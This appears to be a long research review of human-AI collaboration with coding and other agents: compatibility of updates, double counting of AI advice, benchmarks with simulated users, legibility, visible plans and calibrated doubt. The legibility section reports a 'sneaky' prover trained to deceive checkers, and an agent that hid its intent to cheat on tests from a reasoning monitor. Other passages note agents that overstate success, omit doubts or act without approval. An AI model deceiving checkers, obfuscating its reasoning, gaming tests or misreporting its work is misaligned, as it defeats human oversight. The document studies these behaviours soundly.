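The update that fails in new places has the highest solo score. But until the developer notices that it has become worse at checkout jobs, she accepts bad work on them and does database jobs herself that the agent could have done better. Once she has adjusted, she gains 0.03 per job over the current agent, so it takes about 12 later jobs to make up for each job done on old habits. The other update has a lower solo score but helps her from the first day. If updates arrive every few months and each takes weeks to learn, she may be better off with the lower-scoring one.

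Researchers call an update compatible if it still gets right what the old version got right. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes the usual method, which penalises a new model more heavily in training for mistakes that the old one didn't make. The new model ends up somewhat less accurate than it could be, because it gives up some improvements to preserve old successes. The paper's own method adjusts the penalty to each user, because a mistake matters more on the kinds of case that user sees often. It improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy for some groups of users and worsened it for others.

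Compatibility matters most when users have learned something reliable about the old agent. The box-sorting workers could learn when the AI was wrong because its mistakes followed a simple rule. If a coding agent's mistakes seem random, its user has learned little that an update could make outdated. Predictable mistakes therefore make an agent easier to work with, but they also make it harder to replace, because a new agent may fail in different places.

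### Advice that repeats what the person knows

People often blend the agent's answer with their own instead of choosing one, and the result can be worse than their unaided judgement even when the agent is very accurate.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The experiment varied whether radiologists saw an AI's estimated probability of each condition and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI's estimates were based only on the X-ray. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so a reading counted as accurate if it agreed with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

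The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't improve their readings on average or save them time. Seeing the clinical history did improve their readings. The radiologists' own estimates moved towards the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it. Its advice helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure of a case but made those who were confident less accurate.

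The researchers attribute this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as separate evidence although both estimates came largely from the same X-ray. In the researchers' theory, the harm comes from counting the same evidence twice, because a person who only undervalues useful advice still gains from it.

Suppose a shadow on an X-ray makes a disease four times as likely to be present as absent, and a radiologist who sees it correctly estimates the probability at 80%. The AI uses only the same shadow and also reports 80%, so her estimate should not change. If she treats its report as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, and becomes 94% sure. A hospital that treats patients when the probability reaches 90% would then treat this one by mistake.

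Agarwal and colleagues describe both errors with one equation. In simplified form, the person's belief is

log(odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from her own information)

where a person who reasons correctly has b = d = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that she doesn't already have. Undervaluing the AI means that b is smaller than d. With b = 0.5 and d = 1, the radiologist would multiply her odds of 4 by 2, giving 8 to 1, or 89%. That is too high when the AI repeats what she saw, and too low when it has independent evidence of the same strength, since the correct odds would then be 16 to 1. The same habit makes her too sure in one case and not sure enough in the other, so telling her to trust the AI more or less can't fix it.

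A developer might do something similar if she tells the agent that she suspects the discount function and the agent then reports that the function is at fault. The agent may agree partly because she suggested it. Nobody seems to have tested double counting with coding agents, and unlike a radiologist, a developer can often run the code to check. The AI in the X-ray study was also an image classifier that gave only probabilities, whereas an agent that lists its evidence would make it easier to see when it is repeating her guess.

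If double counting is the problem, the most accurate AI may not be the best adviser. Moehring suggests in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly weaker AI can sometimes help a team more if it learned from information the person doesn't have.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of an AI to a particular person as v(A, H) − v(H), where v(H) is how much her own information improves a decision and v(A, H) is how much both sources improve it when somebody uses them perfectly. A solo score measures v(A), the value of the AI's information with no person present. Either value can be much larger than the other. If the AI has only information she already has, its value to her is zero, however high its solo score.

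A doctor and an AI can also have enough evidence together when neither has enough alone. Suppose a disease affects 1 patient in 100, and the doctor treats only patients who are more likely than not to have it. If her examination and the AI's analysis each multiply the odds of disease by 20, either one alone raises the probability to about 17%, too low for her to treat the patient. If the evidence is independent, together they raise it to about 80%, which is high enough.

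In Amin and colleagues' theory, the benefit of assistance is this added value minus a penalty for using the advice badly. What happens as the AI improves depends on how much of its information overlaps with the person's:

- With little overlap, even people who double-count gain from the AI's help at first.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people worse, a stronger one helps them, and a very strong one does better alone.
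- With heavy overlap, the AI's help is never the best option. The person should work alone until the AI is good enough to replace her.

In all three cases the AI eventually does better alone than with the person, unless she gets better at using it. The result assumes that the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of information, so the overlap stays roughly constant as it improves.

### Does a person still add anything when the agent is better?

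Experiments mostly show that a person adds little to an AI that is already better. The 2024 meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Like the group's later analysis, it found that pairs usually do worse than the better of the person and the AI alone, here by a small average of 0.23 standard deviations. Pairs tended to do better than both when the person was better alone, but worse than the AI when the AI was better alone.

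Pairs lost ground on decisions, such as classifying an image, but did significantly better on creating things, such as text. In a decision, the person often has to pick between two answers, so she can help only by knowing when the AI is wrong. When writing or programming, she can keep most of the AI's work and change one part. Agents' work is closer to creating than deciding, though reviewing a finished change is a decision. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis were about decisions and all predate today's agents, so its average result is a weak guide to software development.

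A person can improve on a stronger agent if she knows which jobs to do herself. Suppose 10% of jobs depend on a company's unwritten rules. The agent gets 30% of those right and 97% of the rest, or about 90% overall. A developer gets 80% of either kind right. If she does the jobs that depend on unwritten rules and leaves the rest to the agent, the pair gets about 95% right.

She won't be that precise, and the chance of success falls from 97% to 80% on every ordinary job she takes from the agent. Once she wrongly takes over about 29 of the 90 ordinary jobs, the pair is no more accurate than the agent alone. Suppose a new agent is right on 99% of ordinary jobs and 70% of the others. She can now add at most 1 percentage point, and about five wrong interventions are enough to cancel it. To improve on the new agent, she has to be much better at knowing when to step in, even though she is as good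 at the work as before.

The radiologists' results are consistent with this. When Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each case, taking the cost of radiologists' time into account, they assigned most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's estimate. They would have assigned many more to the pair if the radiologists had combined the information correctly. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025) reports that Moehring also got disappointing results when he gave AI to fact-checkers.

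### How much should the person take part?

In those experiments, the person and the AI usually worked from much the same material. A user can add a lot when she has information that the agent needs. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running the same tasks with different amounts of human involvement. The benchmark has 397 tasks in customer service for shops, telephone companies and airlines, and in coding, research and bargaining. Each model first worked alone, then as an equal partner of a simulated user who could answer questions, comment on drafts and approve or refuse risky actions. GPT-4.1 played the user and did much of the grading.

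The figures below give each of the six kinds of work equal weight.

| Model | Tasks passed alone | Tasks passed with the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.7% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.9% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.1% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Working with a user raised accuracy by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the gains varied enough to change the models' ranking. DeepSeek-V3 did almost as well as GPT-4.1 alone but gained far less from the user. GPT-4.1-mini came fourth alone and second with the user. Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing, apparently because it was too weak to act on what the user told it. A model therefore needs some ability of its own before a user can help it, but above that level its solo score is a poor guide to how much help it can use. GPT-4.1 acted as both user and grader, which may have favoured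 the two OpenAI models.

More user involvement usually helped but sometimes hurt. In coding, GPT-4.1 passed 39.1% of tasks alone, 52.2% as an equal partner, and 63.5% when the user also volunteered relevant information at a fixed point. In research, the figures were 13.3%, 66.7% and 70.0%. Across the two fields, adding the volunteered information let the pair pass 27 tasks it had failed as equal partners, but made it fail 13 it had passed. Wu and colleagues found that in those 13, the user had spoken too early or had distracted the agent with something it didn't need.

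The best form of involvement depended on the task. Having the user answer questions helped most when the request had left something out, and having them comment on drafts helped most when the work needed several rounds of checking. When an action needed permission, agents avoided unauthorised actions in every case if the user could approve or refuse, but in only about half of cases if the user could only answer questions or comment. Letting the user do all three was worse than the best single option in five of six types of task, though some of the groups were small.

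Changing only the simulated user's personality also moved GPT-4.1's pass rate by up to 22 points in coding, 33 in research and 63 in bargaining. The largest change in coding was more than the 13 points GPT-4.1 gained there from having a partner. An agent that does well with one user may do badly with another, and an average over users won't show this.

Wu and colleagues don't report results for the user working alone in their main comparisons, so they show that a user can improve an agent's work but not that the pair outperforms the user alone. Part of the gain also comes from the design of the tasks, because in customer service the user has facts that the agent needs to succeed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models might need less help or make better use of it.

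Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with real people in *Collaborative Gym*. In 150 sessions, 99 participants worked with a GPT-4o agent to plan trips, write surveys of related research or analyse tables of data. The participant and the agent could both edit a shared document at any time. Participants then compared the joint result with a fully autonomous agent's result from the same initial request. They preferred the joint result in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for research surveys.

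People may prefer work they helped to shape, and the autonomous agent had no access to the preferences that came up during the session. The study also has no results for people working without an agent. Still, participants' preference for the joint work is plausible, since a travel plan is good only if the traveller likes it. Participants were least satisfied with the process for research surveys (3.06 out of 5), where they knew the subject well and often had to direct the agent step by step.

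Results with a simulated user were less favourable. Collaborating agents often ran out of steps before delivering anything, because they ignored messages or repeated actions. Among the travel plans that the GPT-4o agent did deliver, quality rose from 0.59 alone to 0.67 with the simulated user. But it delivered only 74% of plans with the user, compared with 87% alone. If undelivered plans count as zero, the average is about 0.49 with the user and 0.52 alone. Real participants always got a finished result because they kept pushing until they had one, but the quality scores don't measure that effort.

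Even in the real sessions, Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65%, such as an agent not reporting what it had done. Part of what a person adds in such a session makes up for the agent's weakness as a partner, so the person would have less to make up for with a better partner.

### Would full autonomy remove the problem?

If agents become good enough to work without people, it may not matter that people use them badly. Wang and colleagues discuss this objection to their own work on human-centred agents. They cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code, and the wider belief that programming will no longer need human effort.

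The acceptance rule supports part of this argument. Once an agent is above the acceptance threshold on every kind of job, the developer accepts everything, and each further gain in accuracy raises the pair's score by the same amount. The developer no longer has to verify the agent's work and has no habits for an update to break. Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, since in their theory the AI alone eventually does best if people don't learn to use it better. On this view, weak transfer is a temporary problem limited to agents of middling ability.

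Wang and colleagues reply that a person's effort shifts rather than disappears. As agents carry out larger tasks, people have to make more decisions about what the result should be, and many of these are personal, specific to an organisation, or dependent on something only one person knows. Programmers, for example, once wrote in assembly language, then in C and Python, and in future they may mostly write specifications and judge results.

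This reply is strongest where the user's goals aren't written down or form only as she sees the work. Even an agent that programmed much better couldn't know that the developer would never allow discounts on gift cards if she hadn't thought about it yet. The reply is weaker where she can state the goal completely and check the result easily, as with making a script run faster or proving a given theorem. An agent could do those jobs alone, and a person who joined in might only slow it down. Between these cases, agents may learn to infer more of what users want from existing code and records, so people's part could shrink without disappearing.

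Responsibility is another reason to keep people involved. Bansal and colleagues warn that their acceptance rule could be dangerous, because a person who stops thinking whenever the AI is confident still has to answer for the result. Some laws may also forbid fully automatic decisions. So it makes sense for a person to approve refunds or database deletions, and the permission tasks in HAS-Bench suggest that explicit approval does prevent unauthorised actions. But being responsible for a decision doesn't make a person more accurate. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had the final say, and the AI still didn't improve their readings on average.

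The hardest question to settle is whether a person can help by catching an agent's rare failures. An agent that is right 98% of the time may still fail in unexpected ways, especially when conditions change, and a person might notice. But people are worst at catching mistakes when mistakes are rare. Wharton Human AI Research's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI also makes careful human oversight more expensive to motivate.

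An invented example shows why. Suppose a worker can inspect a job in 10 minutes and always finds the mistake if there is one. Her employer sees only whether a mistake reached a customer, and pays her a bonus whenever none did. If she skips the inspection, she loses the bonus only when the agent was wrong, which happens with probability q. Inspecting is therefore worthwhile for her only if the bonus is worth at least 10/q minutes of her time. That is 50 minutes per job when the agent is wrong 20% of the time, and 500 minutes when it is wrong 2% of the time. The employer pays this bonus on every job, because her inspections catch every mistake.

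At that price, inspection makes sense only if a missed mistake does damage equivalent to more than 25,000 minutes of work, or about 52 working days. If the employer could see each mistake the worker caught, they could pay for catches instead, and the cost would stay at about 10 minutes per job. So human checking for rare mistakes is worthwhile when the damage would be severe or when the employer can observe the checking. For an internal report that somebody can correct next week, the employer may do better to let the agent work alone and accept the occasional mistake.

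Moehring suggests letting AI decide the cases where its confidence is high while people concentrate on harder ones. Cachon adds that knowing which tasks to leave to AI is a valuable skill, separate from reviewing or repairing its output. Dividing the work this way would have suited the radiologists, whose readings got worse when they saw uncertain advice. It won't catch cases where the agent is confident but wrong, so someone still has to check a sample of the work the agent was sure about.

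## Which changes to agents let the user share in the gains?

A higher success rate improves only p in the cost formula. Makers can also change agents to save the user time on the request (s) and on checking (v), or to help her notice mistakes (d). Researchers have concentrated on four such changes: work that is easier to check, plans the user can read and correct, honest reports of doubt, and training that counts the user's effort against the agent. People have tried some version of each, though often in small trials or with chatbots instead of agents. The more ambitious versions are still proposals or have worked only with simulated users.

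### Work that is easier to check

When an agent's work is clearer, the user should be able to check it faster (lower v) and catch more of its mistakes (higher d). In the discount-bug example, the newer agent succeeded 80% of the time, and each job took an average of 47 minutes of the developer's time. Suppose a clearer version succeeds only 75% of the time, but she can check its work in 12 minutes instead of 20 and catches 80% of its mistakes instead of 60%. Her average falls to 37 minutes. The clearer version would take less of her time than the newer agent as long as its success rate stayed above about 63%, although at that rate it would score far lower on a benchmark.

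The simplest way to let users share in the gains is to have the agent change less at a time. It could return the discount fix alone and list the reworked basket as a separate suggestion, which the developer could accept or refuse. At least half of the longer patches that Wang and colleagues examined included changes the bug didn't require. But no published trial seems to have timed reviewers on shorter and longer patches from the same agent. Rewarding short patches could also backfire if the agent leaves out a test to save lines.

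Agents can also attach evidence to their work. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and edit files for a user. The prototype lists every action the agents take, and the user can click an action to open a screenshot from that moment.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied how people check work with this prototype. Twelve employees of a large technology company, who knew agents well but had never used Magentic-UI, ran three tasks at the same time while thinking aloud. The researchers found that checking work from a list of actions was cumbersome. They then designed a different interface and tested it on question-answering tasks. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident in their judgements, but those judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. In the formula,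 v fell and d stayed about the same. The added confidence could do harm if it leads people to check less next time.

The best evidence to attach probably depends on the job. Wang and colleagues suggest a preview for a web page and, for a data pipeline, a short note on details such as how the code handles missing values. Jarmak recommends sending each kind of fault to the simplest mechanism that can detect it. For the discount bug, an automatic check could look for crashes and a preview could show the price, leaving the developer to judge whether staff discounts should stack. Nobody has tested either recommendation on reviewers.

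### Training for legibility

Makers can also train a model to write legible work, meaning work that people can easily follow and check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They first showed that training a model only to reach right answers could make its solutions harder for people to check.

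They then trained three models against each other:

- a small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct;
- a "helpful" prover earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted;
- a "sneaky" prover earned a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

The researchers repeated this for several rounds, each time retraining the verifier on the provers' latest solutions. Because the verifier was small, the helpful prover had to write solutions that a weak reader could follow. The sneaky prover gave the verifier convincing mistakes to learn from, so that a polished style alone would no longer persuade it.

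As training went on, people with little time per solution became better at checking the helpful prover's work, even though no person had taken part in the training, but worse at checking the sneaky prover's work. This decline fits the result of Wen and colleagues, whose models became more convincing without becoming more accurate, and it means that the same method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people.

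Training the helpful prover for legibility also cut its accuracy gain to about half that of a model trained only for right answers, a loss the researchers call the legibility tax. Whether clearer work is worth the lost accuracy depends on the job. In the discount-bug example, the developer could accept a success rate 17 points lower. But if a program checks the answers automatically, the user gains nothing from clearer work and should not give up any accuracy for it.

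*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding the tax by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. The rewriting model must keep the answer unchanged, so the solver's accuracy should not suffer. With a coding agent, the developer would read a tidied version of the code, which would have to behave the same as the original.

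In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained an agent on coding tasks and penalised it whenever a second model, reading the agent's written reasoning, detected signs that it intended to cheat on the tests. When this pressure was strong, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing down its intentions. Training against any checker can teach a model to satisfy the checker instead of doing honest work, which is the problem the sneaky prover is supposed to reduce.

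The evidence from real readers covers short mathematical solutions. Nobody appears to have trained an agent this way to edit a large codebase and then measured how long reviewers took or how many mistakes they caught.

### Plans the user can read and change

If the agent shows its plan before it starts, the user can correct a wrong assumption while that is still easy. This should raise p. It may also lower v, because she knows what to expect in the result. Reading the plan adds a little to s.

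In the order-cancellation example, the agent assumed that customers could cancel until delivery, and the misunderstandings took up 40 minutes of the developer's time. Suppose reading a plan takes her 2 minutes and one plan in ten contains a mistake of that size. If she notices every such mistake, reading the plans saves her an average of 4 minutes per job, before subtracting the reading time. If she notices fewer than half, reading the plans takes more time than it saves.

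The plan has to include the assumption, though. "Add a cancel button, write the refund code, send a confirmation email" would have looked fine to her because it leaves out the deadline. Requiring a plan that includes "let customers cancel until delivery" has an advantage over training the agent to ask questions, because the agent only has to write down what it is about to do, even if it doesn't realise that the deadline is in doubt.

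Chen and colleagues tested visible plans on real users of OpenHands, with the PULSE method they had used to compare models. In one version, the agent wrote a task list for complex requests but not for simple ones. Users could see the list, and the agent updated it as it worked. In the other version, users saw no plan. Satisfaction was 3.1% higher with the plan (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 4.9%). With only the real ratings, the estimate was 5.3%, but its interval just included zero.

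Showing a task list is a small change to the software, but it raised satisfaction by a useful amount. The gain was perhaps three fifths as large as the 5.0% gain that the same appendix reports for the move from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, although both estimates are uncertain.

It is less clear why users were happier. The paper's main text attributes this partly to the agent understanding them better. It reports that the agent was 12.8% more likely to misunderstand the user without a plan, but the appendix gives different figures.

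| Share of rated sessions | With a plan | Without a plan | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misunderstood the request | 22.2% | 27.7% | 0.17 |
| Agent analysed too little before acting | 30.0% | 37.2% | 0.10 |
| Agent debugged too little | 29.2% | 37.2% | 0.06 |
| Session included a code push | 55.1% | 61.0% | 0.19 |

By these numbers, misunderstandings were about a quarter more common without a plan, but the difference of 5.5 percentage points could be chance. All seven failures the researchers tracked were less common with a plan. However, users with a plan also sent fewer messages, an average of 13.2 compared with 19.2, so there were fewer complaints to find, as in the GPT-5 sessions.

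The text also says that users sent more messages when they had plans, and treats this as a sign of greater engagement, but the appendix shows a decrease. In the GPT-5 comparison, the researchers interpreted fewer messages and fewer pushes as signs that users had given up. Here both fell while satisfaction rose, so the decreases may mean that users had less to correct. The figures for the no-plan sessions are identical to those for Claude Sonnet 4 in the GPT-5 comparison, which suggests that the two tests shared a control group. An unusual run of sessions in that group would have affected both results.

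Chen and colleagues' users saw the plan but didn't have to approve it, whereas Magentic-UI runs nothing until the user accepts the plan. Its lead agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes the plan as a list of plain sentences. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message before accepting it. Mozannar and colleagues chose sentences over a small program because users can understand and change them more easily, although a program could express more complicated plans.

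They expect joint planning to help in four ways. It can settle what a vague request means, let the user add what she knows about how to do the job, draw on her planning skill where it is better than the agent's, and make the work easier to follow afterwards. In their example of added knowledge, an agent asked to buy a laptop charger might plan to search Amazon, while the user might know that only the manufacturer sells the official one. The request isn't ambiguous, so a clarifying question would probably not have revealed this.

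The user can also pause the agent while it works, take over its browser (for example, to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus), and hand control back. The agent can ask her for help too, but it is instructed to do so only for clarification or after the other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues set this rule by trying the system out, because they had no record of when an interruption would have been right.

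Magentic-UI's developers tested these features together on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing and other tools, with a language model playing the user. Magentic-UI solved 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about the task. That gain is large given that it asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks, but it also relied on the user for the final answer in 18%. The test doesn't separate joint planning from help during the work, so it doesn't measure what planning alone contributes.

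A plan made at the start also can't include what the user learns later. Some of the twelve employees in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* changed the plan only after the agent had given what it called its final answer.

A user's ability to step in helps only if the agent then does what the user wants, and current agents are weak at this. Liu and colleagues scored five aspects of collaboration in their tests with a scripted user. Agents did relatively well at keeping their work understandable and at noticing and recovering from failures. They did worse at following changes of direction, reporting risks and limits accurately, and leaving dangerous actions to the user. Agents with the same pass rate could differ sharply on these scores.

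Jarmak distinguishes an approval step that only records a rejection from one that stops the action. If a developer rejects a database change and the agent can still run it, the rejection has no effect. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's permissions one type of action at a time, so that a good record with bug fixes doesn't lead to permission to delete data.

### Honest reports of doubt and unfinished work

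An agent that can identify the weak parts of its work can show the user where to look. Suppose it gives a developer 100 changes, of which 20 are wrong, and each takes 20 minutes to check. If it marks 30 as doubtful, including 16 of the wrong ones, she can check only those and save 1,400 minutes, but she will miss 4 mistakes. She could also spend the saved time checking the doubtful changes more closely. If it marks only 5, including 3 wrong ones, the other 95 contain 17 mistakes. Almost 18% of the unmarked changes are then wrong, compared with 20% of all changes, so the marks hardly help her decide which changes to skip.

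Agents tend to be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour and colleagues asked coding agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made afterwards, even though the agents had far more information by then, but the difference wasn't always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate produced the most realistic estimates.

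*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan et al., 2025) also found overconfidence in every model tested. Most models could still predict better than chance which tasks they would pass and which they would fail. On tasks with many steps, several became more overconfident as they went along.

Calibration and discrimination both matter when an agent estimates its chance of success. Calibration means that an agent succeeds on about 80% of the jobs to which it gives an 80% chance. Discrimination means that it gives higher chances to the jobs it gets right than to the ones it gets wrong. A user can correct for poor calibration. If an agent always claims a 77% chance on jobs where it succeeds 22% of the time, she can discount its estimates until an update changes the pattern. She can't correct for poor discrimination this way, because the agent gives the same estimate for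 good and bad work. Kaddour's and Barkan's results suggest that agents have some discrimination to build on.

Few tests measure whether agents admit that work is unfinished. The closest is Liu and colleagues' trust calibration score, which measures whether an agent accurately reports risks, limits and the state of the task. Trust calibration was one of the weak areas in their results. In one session they describe, the agent protected a secret the researchers had planted but dropped a required feature because of a claim it hadn't verified. The model in Jarmak's data that submitted work in every attempt evidently didn't hold back wrong work.

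In the system Jarmak describes, an agent's own report can only mark a job as ready for checking, and only independent evidence can mark it as complete. This means the remedy doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. It works only where somebody has written an independent check, so it doesn't help with the developer's hardest cases, such as the finance team's report.

Experiments with chatbots suggest that people respond to expressions of doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with an AI search tool. When the tool expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, mostly because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

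Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't improve the answers. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

Both experiments used short answers to questions with known solutions, but a developer faces a harder decision when an agent is unsure about a 400-line change. Stating confidence in numbers may also work less well than stating it in words. Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw an AI's estimated probabilities, and the uncertain estimates made their readings worse. No published trial seems to have given developers an agent that reports realistic confidence and measured whether they checked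 the right changes.

Training could reward honest doubt directly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks reward guessing, because "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. A model with confidence c should then answer only when

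c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which is the same as c > t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points.

The same scoring could apply to parts of an agent's job. An agent that builds the cancellation page and reports that it couldn't test the refund would score higher than one that delivers a broken refund without warning the user. This is a proposal, and it needs a grader who can tell which parts are wrong. Someone would also have to choose t for each user, since a mistake in a throwaway prototype does much less harm than one in the live shop.

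### Putting the user's effort into the score

All of these changes save the user time in one place or another, so a maker could instead train the agent on the total. The agent would earn points for a good result and lose points for the effort it demanded. Imai and colleagues offer one way to measure this. For each session they calculate

P = z(Q) − z(C)

where Q is the quality of the result, C is the length of the conversation with the user's own words counted double, and z expresses each one as a distance from the average for that kind of task, in standard deviations. A session with average quality and unusually little conversation therefore scores above zero. Users' own ratings were a poor substitute for this index, which is a warning against training agents on star ratings. The predictions of satisfaction in Chen and colleagues' study would be a weaker guide still, since they correlated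 with real ratings at only 0.29.

*Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) plots the usefulness of the joint work against the effort the user has put in so far. A good agent keeps the curve rising, so that each further round of conversation is worth having, and doesn't drive the user away before the curve levels off. The paper has also appeared as *Completion ≠ Collaboration* and, in the version published in 2026, as *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*.

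They describe each curve with three measures:

- overall utility is the best quality reached in any round, averaged over tasks;
- refinement gain is the difference between that best quality and the quality of the first draft;
- usability drop is the quality lost if the user gives up after a set number of rounds without progress instead of carrying on to the end.

Overall utility flatters the agent somewhat, because it picks out the best round in hindsight and a user may not recognise it.

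Shen and colleagues tested the measures on travel-planning tasks from Collaborative Gym, with GPT-4o playing a user who had hidden preferences. The simulated user rated the agent's progress after each round, for up to 30 rounds. Scores run from 0 to 1 and average a language model's checks for common sense and for the user's constraints. The researchers compared an agent that only acted or sent messages with one that had an extra step for deciding whether it was a good moment to involve the user.

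| Model | Alone | With user, final plan | With user and extra step, final plan | With user who gives up early | With extra step and user who gives up early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.617 | 0.672 | 0.665 | 0.534 | 0.433 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.441 | 0.637 | 0.310 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.492 | 0.380 | 0.298 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.482 | 0.496 | 0.498 | 0.406 | 0.344 |

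The last two columns show the final score minus the usability drop. Quality improved for about five rounds and then levelled off for every model. The final plan was better than the one the agent made alone in five of the eight combinations and worse in three, often because the agent got stuck repeating actions. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's discussion that collaboration consistently beat working alone. An impatient user did worse than the agent alone in all eight combinations.

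The table also shows that the gain from an upgrade can depend heavily on the software around the model. Moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 raised the solo score by 0.045. With the plain version of the agent, it improved the user's final plan by 0.231, about five times as much. With the extra step, it improved the plan by only 0.028, because the step had already brought the older model close to the newer one. Adding the step to Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved the final plan by 0.196, almost as much as switching to the newer model. However, progress came later with the extra step, and users who gave up early lost more.

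Shen and colleagues didn't train any agents, and they tested only one kind of task with simulated users. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a similar goal in *CollabLLM*. They had a language model play the user and continue the conversation after each possible reply, then rewarded replies that led to a better final result and subtracted points for the text the user had to read and write. When 201 people wrote documents with the trained model, their satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with a baseline model, and they spent 10.4% less time. This is some of the best evidence that such training helps real users, although the model was small and only wrote text in a chat.

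Cursor, a company that sells a code editor, instead trains its autocomplete tool on whether real users accept or reject its suggestions. Wang and colleagues report that the tool learns from these responses more than 400 million times a day, and that a suggestion's timing mattered as much as its content. In 2025 Cursor announced a version that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. But an agent's hour of work gives a much slower and less reliable signal than a line of code that a user can accept in a second.

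In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents for software and research tasks, rewarding them for finishing the task, asking only necessary questions and respecting the user's communication preferences. The trained agents did better than GPT-5 on these goals taken together, but all the users were simulated.

### Two problems with training on effort

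An agent can reduce the user's effort by guessing instead of asking questions, or by leaving doubts out of its summary so that she has less to read. The resulting mistakes turn up later. A score for effort is therefore safe only if it also counts the mistakes she misses, which are the hardest part of the joint outcome to observe.

Effort can also be valuable in itself. Shen and colleagues describe an agent that supplies every step of a student's mathematics homework, which saves the student time but teaches nothing. They also describe a data scientist who receives a finished report with hundreds of lines of code and can't think of useful questions to ask about it. She would have understood her data better if the agent had taken her through the analysis in stages. Imai and colleagues' finding that longer sessions tended to produce better summaries of research is consistent with this. The right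 penalty for effort depends on whether the user also wants to understand the result, which the agent usually has to guess.

Simulated users also may not behave like people. Wang and colleagues say that language models told to act like a person tend to be too cooperative and too similar to one another. Real users forget to mention what they want, change their minds and lose patience. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with real participants in online-shopping support tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations also underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

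Such errors do more damage in training than in testing. An agent trained with simulated users who always answer will learn to ask as many questions as its score allows, and won't learn what to do when a busy developer ignores them. Wang and colleagues propose building simulated users from developers' GitHub histories and recorded sessions with agents, so that they differ in clarity, consistency and expertise. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a simulated user is realistic. The CollabLLM result suggests that training with imperfect simulations can still help, provided that researchers test the trained model on people afterwards.

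### Four measures of a good partner

Makers can improve these qualities more easily if they can measure them. Wang and colleagues propose a formula for each of four:

- task alignment, G = sim(z_H, z_C), is the similarity between what the user meant, z_H, and what the agent took her to mean, z_C;
- steerability, S = E[sim(τ′, τ*)], is the average similarity between what the agent does after the user steps in, τ′, and what it should have done, τ*;
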